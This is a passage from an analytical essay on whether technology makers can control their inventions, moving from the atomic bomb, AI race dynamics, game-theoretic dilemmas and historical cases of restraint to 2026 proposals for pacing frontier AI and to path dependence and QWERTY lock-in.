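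By then Santos-Dumont had nothing to withhold, because other people had also invented aeroplanes and the major powers had their own factories. His fame and his argument gave him at most some influence.

The scientists behind the atomic bomb lost their influence over it before anyone had used it. The physicist Leo Szilard had realised that uranium could probably sustain a chain reaction and feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. He persuaded Albert Einstein to sign the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. Szilard then worked for the project in Chicago.

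By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the project had lost its original purpose. On 11 June Szilard and several colleagues signed the Franck report, which advised against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan on the grounds that it would lose the United States support around the world, hasten an arms race and make an agreement on international control less likely. On 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, Szilard circulated a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. The petition warned that a nation that set the precedent of using the bomb might bear responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation". The Truman administration did not follow this advice. Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the project, but the government had paid for the bombs and owned them.

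A short post by testdrivenzen applies similar reasoning to AI companies. Many researchers join the company they trust most so that the right people will win, which assumes that the winner will stay in charge. But to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, a company would need power over every government on Earth, and governments are unlikely to allow that. The post is speculative, but the Manhattan Project is a clear precedent for a government overruling the experts who built a decisive weapon.

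### How long a lead lasts

The American government's monopoly on the bomb did not last long. The Franck report had predicted that nuclear bombs could not remain a secret weapon "for more than a few years", because scientists in other countries knew the facts the bomb depended on. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

The forecast was right about the timing and the arms race that followed. Its reasoning is harder to confirm, because the Soviet Union built its bomb partly by copying details of the American design, which its spies in the Manhattan Project had supplied. But it also had able physicists, who knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, so spying probably affected when the Soviet Union got the bomb more than whether it did.

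The essayist Gwern writes in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* that a country with a technological lead can sabotage its rivals, bomb them, try to get their programmes banned, share the technology with them, or enjoy the advantage while they catch up. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it could build up an arsenal. Gwern thinks such an attack might in theory have preserved American supremacy but was never going to happen. The United States had the means to defend its nuclear monopoly by force but was not willing to use them.

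Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, asks who "won" electricity, cars or computers. Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, but the balance of power among nations stayed much the same, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Toyota matters as much as Ford, and chip manufacturing is centred in Taiwan, far from where computing began. People who write about AI disagree over whether it would give its first maker a more durable advantage than these technologies did.

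Alexander treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either has them or does not, while most technologies vary in quality. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly worse planes. Alexander expects AI to be similar, so whoever is two years behind would have a somewhat weaker system. He makes an exception for an AI that improves itself so quickly that a lead of months becomes overwhelming overnight. But he thinks nobody would have time to correct such a system, so even its makers would probably lose control of it.

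In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues that a lead of a few years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be decisive in war. He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, compared with more than 3,000 for Iraq. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30. He believes that such a lead would be enough even to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

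The arithmetic is sound if progress speeds up that much and the rival has not begun its own acceleration. It also implies that the advantage is temporary, because a follower three years behind will go through the same rapid progress three years later and close the gap once the leader's progress slows. The leader therefore has to use its advantage to stop the follower before then, which raises Gwern's question again. Aschenbrenner doesn't think inventing superintelligence first would be enough. He warns that security at American AI companies is so poor that China could steal the algorithms, or the finished weights, and wipe out the lead.

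Military superiority also gives a state less control than the Gulf War comparison suggests. In a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates claims that advocates of a race tend to conflate. For instance, an AI that gives a state complete dominance may be possible in principle, but the United States may not be able to build it soon enough. Even if it could, trying might leave it worse off once rivals responded. He adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Better weapons helped it win the 1991 war, which required destroying an army, but did not give it the control over millions of people's behaviour that it needed to decide what Iraq would become after the 2003 invasion.

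Alexander's comparison fits AI better on present evidence, since followers have stayed within months of the leaders. That could change if AI development accelerated as Aschenbrenner expects, because a lead of months would then matter much more. Alexander's examples, like Andreessen's, are also all technologies that became widely used, so they cannot show how often a maker keeps control. Even nuclear weapons, on which the United States soon lost its monopoly, have spread to only nine states, partly because of agreements against spreading them.

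For a first maker to keep lasting power, several things would have to be true of the technology at once:

- Rivals cannot work it out for themselves, even after they learn that it is possible. This is unlikely for anything that meets a widely felt need, unless it also requires rare materials, enormous factories or skills that take decades to build up.
- The maker can use it or sell it without giving away enough for others to copy it.
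- No government or owner can take it away, and the people who understand it cannot easily leave.
- The lead keeps growing, or the maker can use it to stop rivals and is willing to do so.

The machines that print the most advanced computer chips come close to meeting the first two conditions. The Dutch company ASML has for years been the only seller of machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Customers own the machines and can inspect them, but building one takes thousands of specialised suppliers and decades of experience. Even so, the Dutch government decides which countries ASML may sell them to, and ASML has no say in what people do with the chips.

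## Rivalry between makers and agreements to hold back

Suppose ten firms can each make the same dangerous product, and each fully controls its own operations. Any one of them can put the product on the market, and the other nine cannot prevent this by refusing to sell it. A firm that withdraws cuts total sales by about a tenth, or by nothing if its competitors take over its customers. No firm therefore controls whether the world gets the product. The ten could choose either outcome if they acted together, but whether they can do so depends largely on what each gains by selling.

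### Two kinds of race

In the tables below, makers A and B each choose whether to develop a technology slowly, leaving time to make it safe, or fast. Each cell gives A's payoff followed by B's, and higher numbers are better. In this table, going fast is best whatever the rival does:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Maker A does better by going fast whatever maker B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B goes slowly, and 2 instead of 1 if B goes fast. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 2 each, even though neither has reasoned badly and both would have got 3 by going slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

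Now suppose that each maker values a careful outcome for both above a victory over a slow rival:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A goes fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here going fast is best only if the rival also goes fast. This is a trust dilemma, and the outcome depends on what each maker believes about the other. If A thinks B will go slowly with probability p, going slowly is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, to A on average, and going fast is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Going slowly is therefore better when p is above one half. Two makers who would both rather hold back may still race because each suspects the other will go fast.

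The two situations need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a maker always gains one point by breaking a promise to go slowly, so there has to be a penalty for breaking it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than two points. In the trust dilemma, no penalty is necessary, but each maker has to be able to check what the other is doing.

A risk of disaster can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose that a maker who goes fast runs a risk r of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Against a slow rival, going fast is then worth 4(1 − r), which is less than the 3 it would get by going slowly once r exceeds 25%. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth 2(1 − r), which is less than the 1 it would get by going slowly once r exceeds 50%. Between 25% and 50%, the makers face a trust dilemma. Above 50%, a maker does best to go slowly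 whatever its rival does. The payoffs are invented, and different ones would shift the thresholds without changing the general pattern.

People can believe they are in a race when they are not. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes between racing and having incentives that reward it. Chess champions who play chess aggressively at an event that gives prizes only for checkers are not in a chess tournament. Grace's main image is of cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one in before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing a neighbour pull in a horse is no reason to pull in a bigger one unless the contents are probably good. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing high risks on others and not trying to coordinate with rivals they assume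 will not change course.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) applies similar reasoning to governments. It accepts Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this would make a race self-defeating. A rival state that expected such an advantage would have reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew very fast, which is when losing control is most likely. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home. The paper concludes that informed states face a trust dilemma, in which they would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

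The argument is good against anyone who is confident in the assumption. It is weaker in claiming that states could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Companies now develop the strongest AI systems as commercial products, so inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one in the same kind of building.

The prisoner's dilemma may be the better model for companies, and Axios used it in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than what it owns, and the rest of the harm falls on other people. It may therefore gain from going fast at a level of risk where a government, weighing the survival of its whole population, would prefer to hold back.

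### One actor is enough

People who aren't competing and who all want what is best for everyone can also release something dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can take a step that affects them all, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the step's value to the common good, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, most members will see that, but it will still be taken if even one member's estimate is positive.

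If each of N members has a probability p of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 actors each independently have a 5% chance of releasing something, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Even if nineteen of them were certain not to release it, the chance would still be 5%, because the twentieth decides alone. When Bostrom and colleagues set the true value of a release one standard deviation below zero, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial, and with four actors the chance of a release is about one half.

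A clear historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and became one of the country's worst pests.

The 64% figure depends heavily on the actors judging independently. If all 20 judge the same evidence identically, they will all release or all refrain, and the chance of a release falls to 5%. If they form four blocs of five like-minded actors each, the chance is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The average number of releases is one in all three cases, because correlated judgments make it less likely that anyone releases but more likely that several actors do so together. This greatly reduces the expected damage if the first release does all the harm, as with rabbits, but not if the damage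 grows in proportion to the number of releases. Shared judgment also gives no protection against a mistake that everyone makes, such as an error in the evidence they all rely on.

The same arithmetic makes it harder to reach agreements that need everyone's consent. If 20 states must all ratify a treaty and each is independently 95% likely to do so, the chance that all of them will is only 36%. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because a single party can block an action rather than take one alone.

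Bostrom and colleagues recommend that when several people could each act alone, they share information, defer to the group, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one worked example, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates the action's value to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and to 1 with four. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a habit of conformity would have suppressed much progress. It cites people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands when most of his colleagues rejected the idea. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done well over history as a whole, since so many other pressures already discourage people from acting alone. The objection is a good reason not to treat every unilateral act as suspect, but it doesn't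 change the calculation, because 19 actors who oppose a step cannot prevent it by abstaining, whether the step is good or bad.

### Technological determinism

Some writers conclude from competition and independent invention that neither makers nor society can control technology. This view, called technological determinism, holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than anyone's choices shape it.

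The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave the view its bleakest form in *The Technological Society* (1954). He wrote about "technique", meaning every rational method that aims at the greatest efficiency, in offices and advertising as much as in factories. He argued that once people measure two methods and find one more efficient, the choice between them is automatic, and anyone who refuses the more efficient method loses to those who accept it. According to Zimmerman (2026), an essay in *Palladium Magazine*, Ellul compared modern people to the biblical Esau because they sell their freedom for goods and services.

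Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) describes societies that drift, accepting one change after another without deciding where the changes should lead. A large technical system also needs particular fuels, skills, roads and laws, so a society that adopts the system commits itself to supplying them. People then adjust their goals to suit the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. On this account, people can choose but seldom notice that they have a choice.

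Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, defended determinism about AI in a 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*. It argues that the order in which people discover technologies depends mostly on what each one requires. As evidence, it cites how often different people invent the same thing at about the same time, and how similarly civilisations developed without contact with each other. It says someone will build AI that replaces workers entirely, because that will be worth more than AI that only assists them, and the only real choice is whether it comes sooner or later. Mechanize profits if customers and recruits believe this. Its evidence also concerns whether a technology arrives, not who uses it, for what, or under which rules.

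In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg discusses a more cautious version, Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture". It holds that if scientific and technological effort continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. Sandberg points out that this can happen because decisions are spread over many people and large groups always contain a few outliers, as in the unilateralist's curse, without technology having a will of its own. But it can take a long time. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating engine in the 1820s, and most of it wasn't completed until 1991. A delay of that length could give people time to develop defences.

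In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that groups are free to reject a technology that brings wealth or military strength, but they then lose ground to those that adopt it. Their rivals conquer them or take their markets, or the threat leads them to adopt it too. Over time, military and economic competition selects the technologies that confer power, even if nobody likes the result. Dafoe expects this to hold best over long periods and large areas, since a single town or firm has much more freedom over a few years.

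Social constructivist sociologists reply that accounts like these treat the winning design as if it had been bound to win. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued this in 1984 using the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s exciting, while most women and older riders found it dangerous. These groups wanted different things, so no single measure could determine which design was best. The low "safety" bicycle took about 19 years to become the standard. Its air-filled tyres were introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them started to win.

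The bicycle shows that people's interests and arguments shape a design. But the tyre's success also fits Dafoe's argument, since it won over the sceptics by winning races. The two positions mostly concern different scales, as Pinch and Bijker explain why bicycles look the way they do, while Dafoe explains why every great power has adopted railways.

A similar dispute surrounds Kevin Kelly's idea that technology evolves like a living thing. Zimmerman recounts the biologist Jerry Coyne's reply that real evolution depends on chance and could have turned out differently. Zimmerman infers that people choose their own future because they can always build something new. This inference has the same problem as Andreessen's phrase "controlled by people", because the people who build the new thing may not be the ones who wanted a different future.

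### Four cases of restraint

If competition drives adoption, restraint should hold only where competition is weak or where an agreement changes what rivals gain. Japan is a good test. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. The Tokugawa family won those wars and ruled from 1603. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the new government restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths and then let orders dwindle, while the warrior class went back to the sword.

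Later historians have corrected this story. David Howell found that Tokugawa farmers owned many guns, which they used to protect crops from wild animals. Japan kept its guns but stopped fighting wars with them and stopped improving them. The restraint held because a single government had no armed rivals at home and faced little threat from abroad. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders saw how far behind their weapons were and began to rearm. Dafoe's theory predicts both the long pause and its end.

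Nuclear weapons are a harder case for determinists, because competition among states never stopped. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. His figures were partly a warning, so they can't simply be counted as a failed forecast. But many states with the necessary industry held back from building nuclear weapons. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan started weapons work and abandoned it. South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them.

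Several things helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted inspections. This addressed a trust dilemma by reassuring neighbours who might otherwise have built bombs out of suspicion. The United States also protected some of its allies and threatened to withdraw support if they kept pursuing their own weapons. Sandberg adds that secrecy failed, but that enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants, which governments could watch and restrict. He thinks political pressure mattered more than law.

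Restraint under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was far from complete. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty did much less to limit how many weapons the existing nuclear powers built, and by the mid-1980s they had about 70,000 warheads between them.

In the third case, scientists organised the restraint themselves. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about bacteria that carried genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National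 Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into rules for its grants.

As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public funders, and holding back delayed their work by months without ending their careers. But the Asilomar meeting did not deal with biological weapons. In the same years the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a huge programme to develop such weapons with the new genetic methods, in breach of a treaty it had signed. Academic biologists were open about their own work, but nobody could learn from this what military laboratories were doing.

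In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Because immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules partly by shape, such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The scientists thought it was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for it, but left researchers free to make mirror molecules for medicines. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that research. The scientists acted before anyone had a working product or an industry to defend, but their restraint is still untested because nobody has yet been able to make a mirror bacterium.

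### Technologies that few people wanted

A determinist can answer that restraint succeeds only with technologies that few people wanted. Sandberg's survey of bans gives this some support. He attributes the success of the ban on human reproductive cloning simply to very low demand. Interest also seems to have been low in lasers designed to blind people, which an international protocol banned in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. By contrast, recreational drugs are widespread despite decades of enforcement, and the American government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is so easy to copy. None of the bans Sandberg reviews was completely effective, but he concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide on a ban and enforce it.

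Low demand cannot explain every case of restraint, however. Several governments spent years and large sums on nuclear weapons. Biologists badly wanted to use recombinant DNA, and it became the basis of a large industry, although Asilomar only delayed the work and made it safer. The Montreal Protocol later phased out chemicals that had large and profitable markets.

The objection is also circular if the only evidence that few people wanted a technology is that they went without it. A fair test would measure demand beforehand, for instance by how much governments or firms had already spent on the technology.

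An agreement can also reduce demand. A state wants a bomb less if its neighbour has verifiably given one up, or if an ally promises to defend it. Treating low demand as something that exists before any agreement therefore overlooks part of what agreements do. Part of the objection is still important, though. Restraint has a poor record when many people want something, can make it cheaply and can hide it.

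### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Restraint in developing advanced AI is harder because the technology is in high demand, but easier because training the most capable systems takes enormous data centres. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) reprints its main argument, that society may need to buy time to deal with new risks, but each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

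Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September and published a plan for legislation on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He also describes how competition can reward caution. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice.

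Amodei does not think this is enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if all the others were safe. If six companies each independently had a 95% chance of keeping a voluntary promise, the chance that at least one broke it would still be 26%. Amodei's position therefore implies that a careful maker can largely control the danger from its own systems but not the total danger from all makers.

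His plan has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
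- A waiting period would apply before a much more capable model could help to build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give its length as 60 to 90 days.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block models adds a penalty to the payoff tables, and the embedded evaluators let rivals and the public check who is complying.

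Amodei opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful makers can build it safely. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own and put off training its next model from November to January. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this almost worthless in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared Amodei's first proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe course is to stop, and after reading the details he changed the 50 to 85.

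David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, first objected in September, telling the companies that they are the frontier and can simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He saw no need to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", or to replace product liability with a system of government approvals. In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which established firms use regulation to keep out competitors. He wrote that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, specialised models that other businesses build.

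The point about fixed costs is sound for any rule that applies to small developers. It is much weaker against a rule that covers only the few companies able to train the largest models, and Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it delays the leader but not its followers. But a narrow rule would not cover smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about these, since users can download them and remove their safeguards.

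Sacks's alternative, a voluntary agreement, would work only in a trust dilemma, and only if the companies could check on one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by cheating. Antitrust law also makes such an agreement risky, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce look much like a cartel. Product liability gives a maker a reason to be careful, since the maker has to pay for harm it causes. But a court can make a company pay only after the harm has happened, and only up to what the company is worth.

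In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. But Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. Anthropic's interest in a slowdown is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't affect whether the companies are in a race that none of them can end alone.

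So far the companies have signed only a voluntary accord, at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Democrats, who take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

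An American law would also not end the race between countries. Amodei would both seek coordination with China on safety and deny it advanced chips and remote access to data centres. Denying chips could slow China without its consent, and would help even in a prisoner's dilemma. It could also make a trust dilemma harder to escape, because a government that believes its rival is trying to slow it down has less reason to expect the rival to hold back too.

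## Correcting a technology after it has spread

In 1908 few people owned cars, and a government could have required almost any kind of engine or fuel. But nobody knew what to require, because smog, traffic jams and dependence on oil were decades away. These effects are now well known, but cars are harder to change because roads, refineries, suburbs and millions of jobs depend on them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

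The British scholar David Collingridge used this example in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that these conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it but know too little about its effects to say how. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

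A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, traces both halves of the dilemma to the same process. A technology's effects become visible only as people put it into products, use it widely and build it into the economy, and those steps also make the technology expensive to change.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts, and the poor record of predictions about technology's effects supports him. He advised people to choose technologies that stay easy to correct, meaning that a mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply, does little damage and costs little to undo. Technologies are harder to correct if they take a long time to build, come in large units, need heavy investment or depend on special infrastructure. Genus and Stirling list the cases in which Collingridge found these features, including nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space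 shuttle.

Keeping a technology correctable usually means giving something up. Suppose a power company can meet the demand it expects with one large station for £10 billion or twenty small ones for £0.6 billion each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost £2 billion more. If only half the demand appears, the company can stop after ten small stations, having spent £6 billion, and save £4 billion. On these invented figures, the small stations are the better choice if the chance of low demand is above one third.

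In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objects that nobody can do this calculation for a truly new technology. He points out that deciding how much to give up for correctability requires some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says people lack. In 1908 nobody knew that cars would make it necessary to monitor the air, let alone what the monitoring would cost. Croy adds that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS cure. He recommends developing several designs at once and making sure some are easy to correct.

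Croy is right that people cannot work out how much to give up to keep a technology correctable, but they can sometimes judge how correctable it is without knowing what will go wrong. Releasing a chemical that stays in the air for a century is harder to undo than releasing one that breaks down in a week, whatever harm either causes.

### How early chance becomes lock-in

Changing an established technology is hardest under lock-in, when so many people have built on it that most won't take on the expense of replacing it. A simple experiment called the Pólya urn shows how chance can decide which technology becomes locked in. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, so the first few draws can strongly influence which colour ends up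 in the majority.

1. On the first draw, each colour has a chance of 1/2. Suppose the ball is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one blue.
2. Red now has a chance of 2/3. If it comes up again, the urn holds three red balls and one blue.
3. Red now has a chance of 3/4, and another red ball makes it four to one.

The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the chance of three heads in a row with a fair coin.

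Later draws matter less because each adds one ball to a larger total. The first draw moves red's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. When the urn holds 100 balls, half of them red, the next draw moves the share only to 50.5% or 49.5%. The share also has no tendency to return to 50%. If 70% of the balls are red, the next ball has a 70% chance of being red, so on average the share stays at 70%.

The share therefore settles, but it can settle at any value. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. Even someone who knows the rules perfectly cannot predict which it will be. The early draws strongly affect the result, though. If the first ball is red, red has a 3 in 4 chance of a majority in the long run. If the first three are red, the chance is 15 in 16.

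The losing colour keeps its share in this version, but not if the rule favours the leader more strongly. Suppose on each turn someone draws three balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and then adds one ball of whichever colour came up most often. A colour with two thirds of the balls now gains a ball on 74% of turns, so its share tends to grow, and one colour eventually makes up almost the whole urn.

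The economist Brian Arthur found the same pattern in a model of technologies competing for users (*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, 1983). In the model, people arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it, because its makers learn to improve it.

Suppose a person gets 10 points from the technology they prefer and 6 from the other, plus one point for each earlier user of the one they choose. At first everyone picks their favourite, and the lead moves back and forth at random. Once A is five users ahead, its lead outweighs the four-point preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on, including people who prefer B. With these numbers, one technology locks in after 25 users on average.

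The subsidy needed to reverse the outcome grows with every new user. Just after A locks in, a subsidy of 2 points would persuade people who like B to choose it again. A hundred users later, A is 105 users ahead, and the subsidy must exceed 101 points. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to rescue the losing technology may drive out the winner rather than leave the two in balance. The published version, Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, notes that expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people have a reason to choose whatever they think others will choose.

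The technology that wins in the model may not be the one that would have served people best if both had been developed equally. But lock-in depends on the benefits of popularity continuing to grow. If they stop growing, both technologies can survive. The market also tends to divide between several technologies if popularity makes each one more expensive, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best sites for dams.

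### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David traces in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming, and the Remington company put the machine into production in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs avoided jamming altogether, and the main row of one had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

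According to David, touch typing decided the contest. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was more useful to an office if typists already knew its layout, and a layout was more worth learning if many offices used it. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. David links this to the urn, because each typist who chose QWERTY made the next more likely to choose it. Railways can lock in a track gauge in a similar way. *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more connecting lines use it.

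David believed that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented another keyboard layout in the 1930s. The US Navy reported from a wartime experiment that the layout's greater speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis looked for that evidence and found it very weak. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. In *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason, they described eventually finding a copy of the Navy report at the headquarters of an organisation that promoted the Dvorak keyboard. According to the report, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 given more practice on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the two groups' starting speeds were measured differently, which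 cut the QWERTY group's reported gain by almost half. Earle Strong, a later expert, said that Dvorak himself had run the experiment.

Strong ran a more careful test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to get back to their old QWERTY speeds. When they kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, the QWERTY group improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of many typing contests in the 1880s, with fast performances on other keyboards as well, so QWERTY had faced real competition.

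"The Fable of the Keys" refutes the claim that QWERTY is much worse than Dvorak, though Strong's 1956 typing test, part of its evidence, was small. It doesn't show that people could easily switch from QWERTY. On Strong's figures, each typist would need more than 100 hours of practice on Dvorak to regain their old speed. A standard can be adequate and still very hard to replace, but the difficulty of replacing it becomes a problem only if people later discover something wrong with it.

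Liebowitz and Margolis's stronger, more general argument is that people often abandon established products. Computer users left CP/M for DOS and DOS for Windows. A company with a better product can pay for training or make the product work with what customers already own, neither of which happens in Arthur's model. Someone with enough to gain may therefore pay to overcome lock-in. But a company has little reason to pay if the established product harms people who will never be its customers.

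### Leaded petrol

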